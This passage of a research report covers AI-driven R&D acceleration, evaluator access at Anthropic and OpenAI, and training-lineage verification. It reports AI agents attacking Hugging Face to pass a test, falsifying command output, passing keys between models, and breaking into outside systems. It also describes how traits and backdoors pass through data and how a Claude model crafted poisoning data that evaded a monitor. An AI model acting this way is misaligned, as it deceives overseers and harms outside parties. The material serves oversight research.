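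METR published its assessment of the August report alongside the main study on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because faster research shortens the time available to prepare for the next models without making the present ones dangerous.

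That same week, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

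This explanation allowed Anthropic to accept the threshold without conceding that the August report had been wrong. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so this is a legitimate use of it, and acting on a forecast is safer than waiting. But the same rule could have applied in August if Anthropic already expected its next models to push the pace above 2. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts, but their details are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell when the company's expectation changed.

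The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning when the confidence interval for the main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval would trigger safeguards if a developer must act once it can no longer rule out a doubling, but not if it must act only once it is confident of one. Anthropic's August wording was closer to requiring confidence. For a threshold meant as an early warning, it makes more sense to act when a doubling can't be ruled out, even though this will cause some false alarms.

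The result surprised people who had followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result upward.

### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

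METR's staff at Anthropic were embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic described the arrangement, which covers six METR staff, on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access better than its authority. Bank examiners work for a government agency and have a legal right to see the books, and the bank cannot shorten their report to the agency. METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic was able to drop the check on computing power halfway through the study.

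Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick the most lenient reviewer, but the Trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

OpenAI announced its arrangements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four assessors reduces dependence on any one organisation's judgement, but the agreed scopes could still leave gaps between them. METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

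Delaying a finding can matter as much as redacting it. If progress has doubled in speed, then during a three-month delay the company makes as much progress as it used to make in six months. So an evaluator may need to warn someone before its report is ready to publish.

This kind of access produces findings that tests on a finished model could not. In a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents up to July 21, and found several, as Bot Mutiny also reports. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Evaluators need to be able to return and check the fixes, which a short visit does not allow.

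### Can anyone trust a finding without its evidence?

A sceptic can reasonably object that the redactions leave readers to accept the measurement on METR's authority. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because detailed figures on which methods had produced the gains would help competitors copy them, and a study meant to measure the pace of the AI race would then accelerate it. But the explanation also covers anything Anthropic would prefer to hide for commercial reasons, and only the company decides where to draw the line. The redactions removed most of the strongest evidence, so it is difficult to call them "narrow".

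The agreement gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A few redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than reading a report that appears complete.

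The evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is partly public, and outsiders can compare it with Epoch's index and with the models Anthropic releases. The reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI are redacted, as Cotra points out. The public can therefore partly check the first condition of Anthropic's threshold but has to rely on METR's judgment for the second. It also has to rely on METR for the outlook for the next year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Lorica, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion.

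Publishing everything would not have settled the question either, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it. This is a good reason for more people to see it, since a second team might interpret it differently.

METR had some reason to be gentle with Anthropic, since it notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still criticised the redactions prominently and disputed the wording of the August report. This is evidence of independence, though METR may have chosen to leave out more severe criticism. Anthropic's interests are mixed. It may want investors to think it is improving quickly because it is about to sell shares, but it may also prefer a figure just below its safety threshold of 2.

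Anthropic could publish some of the missing information without helping competitors much, either by giving ratios instead of absolute values or by releasing the redacted passages after a year, when rivals would have less use for them. For the rest, the best remedy is a second reader with the authority to demand the full version. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that Congress should ask for the complete report. Legislators could then have independent experts privately check METR's reasoning, including the 80% figure, which no outsider can now reconstruct.

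## Tracing how a model was built

An evaluator inside a developer can measure how fast its models are improving, as METR did at Anthropic. To trace a model's fault to its source, the evaluator also needs to know how the developer built the model, including which earlier models wrote the training data and which graded it. This history matters because experiments since 2025 show that reading the data and testing the finished model can both miss faults.

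### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told one language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format and trained a second model, the student, on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's, although its training data never mentioned animals. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in a small open model. They tried more training settings on that open model and found the effect for other animals too. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

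The effect is strongest when teacher and student start as copies of the same base model. Whatever makes the teacher prefer cats also slightly changes which numbers it picks. When a student with the same starting weights learns to pick those numbers, training moves its weights in roughly the direction the teacher's moved, so the student acquires the preference too. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for this, and they failed to pass traits between models with independent starting weights.

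*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared base isn't necessary but makes a large difference. The study trained thousands of small students. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students did, and the median gain was less than 1 point. But one of those students gained 61 points, so using a different base doesn't guarantee safety.

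Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they adjusted all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small add-on. It also mostly vanished when a student's standing instructions in testing differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while adjusting all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

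The evidence on countermeasures is mixed too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in one family of models. A more targeted method is to ignore the few places in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different things. This mostly stops the transfer, according to research described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). But to find those places, a developer has to know which model wrote the data.

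Students can inherit abilities from a teacher, as well as preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data from a better teacher raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%. Students also inherited backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered only by a particular cue.

A trait can even pass from one model to another through grades. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a small student model write lists of numbers or invented words, while a judge model that preferred one animal scored them. The student never received any text from the judge, but its preferences shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 48 combinations of model, judge and task. The shifts were small, typically several percent in the relative likelihood of two animals, and often too small to change the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected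 no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. When the judges instead favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies did appear in the students' writing. This version of the effect is the closest to real practice, because developers commonly use models as judges.

### Data that passes inspection

Developers screen training data for harmful content, often with another model as the monitor. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) stress-tested this defence in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but would get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

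The game was deliberately one-sided, and Anthropic has other defences, so the result doesn't suggest that such data has reached a commercial model. But it does mean that passing the screen is weak evidence that data is harmless, especially if whoever wrote the data could learn how the screen works. An agent that writes training data could learn this if it can see which items the screen rejects, even if nobody has told it to cheat.

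Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that combining datasets can create a backdoor that screening each one separately would miss. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write number lists for requests that contained a certain name. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added many clean, ordinary lists without the name, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name and to none of the others.

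Their explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the first dataset, so training puts little pressure on the student to link German to the name. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, and this contrast lets the student learn that link.

A similar pattern appeared with examples of cheating on tests, paired with an instruction that openly asked for the cheating. After training on these examples alone, the student gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that instruction, much like an untrained model. With clean examples mixed in, the rate rose to 16%. The rate under a normal instruction did not change, so a routine test would have missed the increase.

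These were small models, and most of their answers were still fine. But an auditor could approve both datasets separately and miss the effect of combining them. To catch this, the auditor would have to know which data the developer mixed together for each training run.

### What a lineage record holds

A lineage record lists the models, data, graders and code that went into building a model. Software companies already keep similar lists, called bills of materials, of the components in their products. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that produces one for AI training. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and the training settings. The system returns the trained model with a signed document that identifies the inputs and outputs. Anyone with the document can later check whether a file matches one it identifies.

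To be useful for the development loop, a record would need more than this:

- the weights that training started from, and the record for the model they came from
- every dataset in the run, the proportions in which the developer mixed them, and the version of any model that wrote or filtered them
- every grader, including its version and its instructions
- the training code and settings, and which models helped to write them
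- the scaffolds in which these models worked

Models that only filter data belong on the list because they can apparently pass on a hidden trait just by choosing which examples to keep, according to research cited in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

The record can identify files by their cryptographic hashes without containing them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If each log entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who changes an old entry has to recompute every later hash to keep the log consistent. The developer can sign each new entry and send its hash to an outside party, who could then detect any later change to the history.

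### Checking the record against the training run

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded it, but doesn't show that the developer trained the model on that file. Someone could check this by repeating the training and comparing the results, but that would take as much computation as the original run. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that the developer save copies of the model at intervals, so that a checker can repeat only the training between some of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted this approach to large training runs, but noted that researchers had already found ways to cheat an earlier version of the check.

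Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker of which data produced a set of weights. One of their methods relies on models briefly remembering recent training examples unusually well, so a checker can use a saved copy of the model to test whether it had just trained on the examples in the developer's training record. However, Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the method is poor at catching extra data that the developer left out of the record.

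Liu and Sharma's own system takes a small fingerprint of the model after every training step, adds it to a signed chain, and repeats about 1% of the steps to see whether they give the recorded result. If the checker repeats each step with probability p, and k of the steps are false, then the chance of missing all of them is roughly:

chance of missing every false step = (1 − p)^k

If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, a single false step would escape 99% of the time. One hundred false steps would all escape 37% of the time, and 500 would all escape less than 1% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at catching sustained cheating than a single altered step. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system caught nearly every change to the training data that earlier research suggests is large enough to poison a model. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most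 19% and used up to 11% more memory.

The system relies on a program that runs on the developer's own machines, and assumes that the developer can't forge its output. This may be reasonable for a university group that wants to prove an honest result, but it is a much bigger assumption for a company with hundreds of skilled engineers and a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

A zero-knowledge proof, which would need less trust, is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a certain result, and it reveals nothing else about the inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this isn't yet practical for the whole training of a large language model. An earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image-recognition network. Liang, Guo and colleagues instead prove how a finished model performs on test material that the auditor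 chooses after the developer has locked in the weights. Proving the main operations for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, which is fast enough to be useful, but the proof doesn't show how the developer built the model. Liu and Sharma cite a paper that is more optimistic about proving the training itself, *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training is Possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

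Secure hardware could fill some of the gaps. A tamper-resistant chip can provide evidence of which software ran and which data it processed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as a complement to cryptographic proofs for cases where those proofs require too much computation. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proofs of training still require research and development.

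| Method | What it can establish | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashes and signed logs | Nobody has changed the files or entries since the developer recorded them | Practical for frontier models |
| Repeating a sample of training steps | The recorded data and settings very probably produced these weights | 2 billion parameters, on two chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole training run | The developer followed the stated training procedure | Small networks only |
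| Zero-knowledge proof of a finished model's results | How the model performs on chosen tests | 13 billion parameters, main operations only |

Frontier developers could start hashing and signing their records now, since computing a hash takes little more work than reading the file once. Repeating a sample of the training steps is the most promising of the stronger methods, but scaling it from two chips to many thousands is a big jump. Even a perfect proof of training would cover only the step from data to weights. It wouldn't show which model had written or graded the data, so that part of the record would still depend on logs.

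### When a grader turns out to be flawed

Suppose a developer has several models. Model B writes a million solutions to programming problems, model A grades them, and model C trains on the quarter with the highest grades. C later writes training data for D. Another team trains A further to make E, while F trains on B's ungraded solutions. Months later, testers discover that A gives high marks to programs that cheat, for example by containing the expected answers instead of computing them.

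If the record is complete, investigators can mechanically find the models that A could have affected. They draw an arrow from each model or dataset to everything it helped produce, then follow the arrows forward from A.

| Model | Connection with A | Descendant of A? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | Wrote the solutions that A graded | No |
| C | Trained on the solutions that A picked | Yes |
| D | Trained on data written by C | Yes, through C |
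| E | Started from A's weights | Yes |
| F | Trained on B's solutions before A graded them | No |

Without the record, the developer might check only E, because E is the only one that looks like a new version of A. The developer could easily miss D, which never came into contact with A or anything A had graded.

The investigators should also follow the arrows backwards. If A learned to reward cheating from a dataset that B's developers also used, B may have the same flaw without being A's descendant, and F would need checking as well. Version numbers also matter, because if the flaw appeared in A in March, the solutions it graded in February are probably safe.

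But the record doesn't show whether C inherited the flaw. Most obviously, A could have let cheating solutions through and C could have learned from them, even if the two models don't share a base. If the developer has kept the data, it can fix the grader and regrade the solutions. Suppose the repaired grader rejects 5,000 of the 250,000 solutions that C trained on. That is only 2%, but the experiments by Clarke and colleagues give reason not to assume that the other 98% diluted the problem. The developer would have to test C directly, or train two small models, one with the rejected solutions and one without, and compare them.

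A could also have passed on a hidden tendency through its pattern of grades. The record shows whether A and C share a base model. If they don't, the results from Kim and Choi and from Tang and colleagues suggest that such transfer is much less likely. If they do, C needs closer examination, though a test could still miss behaviour that appears only after a particular cue.

In a real company, the list of descendants might be too long to be useful. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so nearly every new Claude model is in some sense a descendant of the previous one. Investigators would have to rank the connections by how serious they are. Starting from a flawed model's weights is probably the most serious, followed by training on its outputs and then training on data it graded. Using a program the flawed model helped write would usually matter least, unless the program was a grader or a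 data filter. This ranking is only a rough guide, and nobody has tested it on frontier models.

### Secrets, volume and false entries

A detailed lineage record would help a competitor copy the model, so developers will resist handing it over. The papers from 2020 and 2023 on repeating parts of a training run both expected this objection. Much of it could be met by giving different people only the parts of the record they need. An outside body could hold only the hashes, which reveal almost nothing, while an embedded evaluator reads the full record on the company's premises. If a fault were found, the evaluator could ask for the relevant files and check them against the hashes to confirm that they were the originals. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, as it does with METR's redacted findings. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already accept some disclosure of this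 kind in their reports to the AI Office.

The volume of material is less of an obstacle than it seems. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found this set in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

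A frontier developer can therefore search half a billion records. The first search failed because Anthropic didn't know which of its transcripts came from tests with internet access. A good index would have prevented this, which is a reason to keep better records. Large volumes also make developers depend on AI for review. In this case, a Claude model reviewed the conduct of other Claude models, and a flaw they shared could have affected the review.

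False entries are a harder problem. Signing a log doesn't make its entries true, and a run that was never logged leaves no gap. Some false entries would come from the agents rather than the company. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified the output of some commands. The software that runs the training should therefore write the entries, and agents should have no access to them. The same precaution applies to logs of what AI researchers do.

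The best available checks on a dishonest company are to repeat randomly chosen training steps and to compare the company's records with other evidence, such as the total computing power it used. A large unexplained difference could point to an unrecorded training run. Employees who know about such a run could also report it, although the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover few of them. None of this would reliably catch a small, deliberate omission. But honest mistakes are probably more common than fraud, and records help with those. For example, a complete list of versions might have stopped OpenAI from overlooking one when it shut down its research model in July.

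### Unknown and disputed ancestors

Many developers start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. According to *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names. This means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. A user can see that the weights differ from the original but can't tell whether the person who altered them also added a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 small models by interfering with their internal activity. The method that worked best required knowing the cue that triggers the backdoor, which a real user wouldn't know.

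If nobody recorded a model's history, a developer can't reconstruct it but can note that it is unknown. The developer could then choose a copy whose hash matches the original developer's release, or avoid using models of uncertain origin for grading and data generation. A matching hash would not reveal the original release's own ancestry, which may be secret.

The people involved sometimes disagree about which earlier models contributed to a new one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and legal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique, according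 to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

Each side can see only part of what happened. An American company can tell that certain accounts sent a suspicious number of questions, but not what the customers did with the answers. The Chinese developers know what they trained on, but they have little reason to publish a full lineage record, which would expose them to complaints from their rivals. Even they may not know how much of their data came from American models, because text written by those models is all over the internet and gets into datasets without anyone intending to distil a model. Outsiders trying to settle the question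 face the general difficulties of verification between countries.

Even a complete record would resolve only part of the dispute, because it could show how many of Claude's answers a Chinese model had trained on, but not how much worse the model would have been without them. The dispute may matter less for safety than it seems to, because the Chinese companies generally train their own base models. If the results from small models also hold for larger ones, hidden traits would rarely pass from Claude to these models, although a Chinese model can still copy any bad habit that is visible in Claude's answers.

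### Changes outside the weights

A record of weights and training data leaves out improvements to the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, note that developers' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after training events, such as a finished training run. An agent that rewrote its own tools between assessments could become more capable without triggering a new one.

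Their argument starts from a simple limit. If an agent keeps revising a piece of work, and the quality of the work can't rise above some ceiling, then:

sum of all future gains ≤ ceiling − starting quality

The gains must therefore shrink towards zero as long as the ceiling stays where it is. But an agent might raise the ceiling without any change to its weights. For example, it could write a program that tests each repair in isolation, keep the program, and later make repairs that it previously couldn't check. The authors assume that the weights still set an ultimate limit on what any scaffold can achieve. On that assumption, freezing a model would prevent unlimited improvement, but it wouldn't guarantee that improvement slows down soon.

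This is still a hypothesis. The paper proposes testing it by holding the model fixed and giving it better tools one at a time, but that experiment hasn't been run. In the data the paper does have, improvement levels off. When Claude Sonnet revised its solutions to 55 coding tasks, the average gain fell from 0.16 to 0.03 over three rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code that changed also fell as each session went on, but the same was true of human programmers before AI tools existed. We can learn little from either result about agents that rewrite their own scaffolds.

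There is better evidence that scaffolds affect how a model behaves. In OpenAI's tests after the July attack, models could be far less dangerous with ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold than with those its researchers use. An assessment of the weights in one scaffold may therefore be weak evidence of how they behave in another. A lineage record should include the version of each scaffold. A large change to the tools or permissions of agents doing research should prompt a new assessment, just as a training run does. The record should also cover any storage that agents can write to, because in July, OpenAI's agents used a server to pass keys and code from one model to another.

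## Grading development loops by how far they run without people

A lineage record shows which models and data went into a new model, but not how far people directed the work or whether they could have stopped it. Three proposals from 2026 would base regulation on how much control people have over the work. Existing thresholds mostly concern what a model can do or, at Anthropic, how fast the company's models are improving. Under the new proposals, the rules would depend on the job a developer gives its model. Claude could help an engineer repair a function without formalities, but would need someone's approval before changing how its successor learns.

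### Where each proposal draws its lines

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes recursive self-improvement as a loop with two steps. In the first, an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable. In the second, the improved version makes further improvements. By this definition, work that lacks either step is routine development, even if AI writes most of the code. A model that designs a better successor completes the loop only when the successor takes over the design work.

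The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, expects recursive self-improvement to develop gradually, as improvements to models, tools and the software that coordinates agents add up. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines which configurations call for stronger safeguards. IST wants systems that can modify their own behaviour to be monitored more closely, with a procedure for escalating warnings. This covers more than the full development loop, since an agent that rewrites its own instructions would qualify even if its weights never changed. There is no consensus yet on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. IST started a project to identify them in August, with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as its partner, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement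 (RSI)* (2026).

A Chinese business newspaper, the Economic Observer, published a more detailed scheme in July, which appears on a news site as Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"). The essay criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals because they start from a model's abilities and the risk of catastrophe, and don't break the loop into steps that a regulator could control separately. It proposes five levels:

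| Level | What the AI does | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research and development | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises something automatically towards a fixed goal | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limit its access to resources and submit to outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Get a special licence and accept continuous audits |
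| 5 | Carries out full recursive self-improvement | Never develop it unsupervised; use the highest level of security and get a joint international assessment for every experiment |

Four "gates" would keep the loop from running entirely without people. The capability gate limits what an AI may change and how much original research it may do. The resource gate controls the AI's access to key resources. The evaluation gate separates the stages of the work, so that no single system can propose a change, make it and judge the result. The deployment gate requires a person to approve every major change.

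These gates fit a formula that the essay borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014):

speed of improvement = optimisation power / resistance to improvement

Optimisation power is the effort and resources that go into making a system more capable. An AI that works on itself adds to that power, and the gates would increase the resistance.

Good evidence supports separating the judge from the system it judges. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a review of four decades of self-improving programs, describes how EURISKO, a 1981 program, learned to add false credits to its record of who had discovered what. In a recent experiment where a model judged other judges, its scores drifted upwards. The review recommends keeping the evaluator and control over permissions out of reach of the changing system.

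The third proposal comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and relies more on institutions. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, reject a moratorium as unrealistic, because it would need the agreement of every leading developer in every major jurisdiction and a way to verify it. They propose approvals instead. Before each research project, human researchers would sort the AI's expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work could go ahead at full speed. Anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the next model's training or to the tests it will face, would need a written justification and a person's approval.

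Automated monitors would check the AI's work and could freeze it at any time. Only a member of an external review panel could lift a freeze. This would keep company staff from overruling a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff effectively did on June 27. The panel would report to a government body and could bypass the company's board. A copy of the full record would stay outside the company. A person would always have to approve creating or promoting a successor model, however routine the steps that led to it.

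Ginns and colleagues tested their structure on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each resembling something that AI systems had already done in experiments. The structure stopped three of the five before they took effect. Because its designers ran the test themselves, and only on paper, it gives little evidence of how tired reviewers or an uncooperative company would behave.

### Three set-ups under the three schemes

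The schemes are easier to compare on concrete cases. In the first, an engineer asks a coding assistant for a function, reads it and adds it to the codebase. In another, an automated search generates thousands of versions of a program and keeps those that score best on a test written by people. In the last, agents choose their own experiments and use the results to alter the next model's training. Applied to these cases, the definitions give roughly the following results:

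| Set-up | Institute for Security and Technology | Economic Observer essay | Ginns and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding assistant | Routine | Level 1 | Routine |
| Automated search with a fixed goal | Routine, unless it improves the system that runs the search and the improved version searches again | Level 2 | Routine if easy to undo; a written case if it changes the next model's training or tests |
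| Agents that choose experiments and alter training | Recursive self-improvement once the new model takes over the work | Level 3, or level 4 if the agents do most of the work | Written cases for changes to training, and a person's approval of the successor |

The three schemes disagree most about the automated search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, uses the company's Gemini models to propose algorithms and an automatic test to select the best. DeepMind has used it to schedule work in data centres, design chips and improve AI training. The scheduling would count as fairly harmless under all three. If the same software improved the training of the next Gemini, it would still be at level 2 in the Chinese scheme, because people had fixed the goal. The British scheme would require a written case, and the American definition would apply once the new Gemini ran the next search.

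The Chinese scheme is probably too lenient on loops with a fixed goal, because such a goal can still lead to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's agents had a fixed goal in July, when they attacked Hugging Face to score well on a test. Level 2 requires isolation and logs, which are useful only if the isolation holds and someone reads the logs.

But because the British scheme applies its risk tiers to individual actions, agents could take over most of the research through thousands of small, reversible changes, none of which would need a written case. A person would still have to approve the successor, but only after nearly all the work was done. Level 4 of the Chinese scheme would take effect earlier because it depends on the share of the work that AI does.

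No large developer fits neatly into one level. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI made 91.3% of the code changes inside Google DeepMind as of September. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a batch of changes to the shared code) were almost fully autonomous, meaning that a person had given instructions fewer than three times. Google DeepMind looks like level 4 by the first measure but much lower by the second. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of experimental models, with AI running experiments that people directed. That could be level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how closely people direct the experiments.

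Grading projects therefore makes more sense than grading companies, and it should be done often. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. A regulator that graded the company once a year would have missed nearly all of this rise.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

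According to Huxiu, a Google DeepMind leader said in a November 29 interview that the company had recursive self-improvement working internally, meaning that one generation of AI was helping to design, develop and test the next. Huxiu's article disputes the label because people still direct or correct most of the work. The two sides define the term differently, so they could disagree even if they accepted all the same facts about DeepMind.

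The British government's definition is close to the article's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reserves the term for full automation, with no human intervention needed. Under the Economic Observer essay's longer test, an AI must identify its own weaknesses, propose new methods, build a new version, judge whether that version is better and safe, and repeat the process with less human help each time. The essay concludes that no public example passes. OpenAI's staff still controlled the goals, basic architecture and computing power for GPT-5.3-Codex. AlphaEvolve depends on tests that people write. HyperAgents, a system from Meta researchers, can rewrite the agent that does the rewriting, but it doesn't retrain the underlying model.

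Other researchers care less about whether people are involved. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, start from a simple description of machine learning:

h = A(B, E)

A learning system turns experience into a way of behaving. It has built-in preferences about what to conclude from that experience, which people normally choose in advance. A self-improving system has an update procedure that revises those preferences. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the system also revises the update procedure, because it then changes how it will make its later changes. Even then, people may approve each revision.

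Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction, using the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's terms weak and strong recursive self-improvement. A weakly self-improving system gets better at tasks within a fixed method and eventually runs into diminishing returns, while a strongly self-improving one gets better at improving itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong version.

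The experimental evidence so far supports them. According to Huxiu's September review, a research agent called AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements, with gains that carried over to tasks it had not seen. But nobody has shown that its later versions were better at making the next improvement. One could test this by giving the old and new versions the same starting system and budget, then comparing how much each improves that system. Pu and colleagues recommend such paired comparisons.

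| Definition | What makes the loop recursive | Could people still approve each round? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The improved system makes further improvements | Yes |
| AI Security Institute | The process needs no human intervention | Yes, but it would run without them |
| Ginns and colleagues | AI proposes, makes, evaluates and integrates the changes without human involvement | No |
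| Economic Observer essay | The AI completes all five steps and needs people less each time | Yes, but with a shrinking role |
| Pu and colleagues | The system revises its own method of improvement | Yes |

The last column matters for regulation. If a law applied only to loops without human involvement, a developer could escape it by having an employee approve each new model, even if the employee understood nothing about it. Ginns and colleagues face a similar problem because they define recursive self-improvement as excluding people, then propose to govern it by requiring a person to approve every successor. Any loop that followed this rule would fall outside their definition, even if the approval were a formality and people had no real part in the loop.

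Numbered levels don't solve the problem, because several incompatible scales are in use. In Huxiu's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), level 5 means an AI can modify its own method of improvement. In the Economic Observer's scheme, level 5 means the full development loop. A small laboratory experiment might reach level 5 on Huxiu's scale but only level 3 on the Economic Observer's.

A law would work better if it named the steps it restricts, such as letting an AI change its successor's training or choose its successor's tests. Regulators could then enforce the rules without first deciding how to classify the whole process.

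### Is there a "self" that improves?

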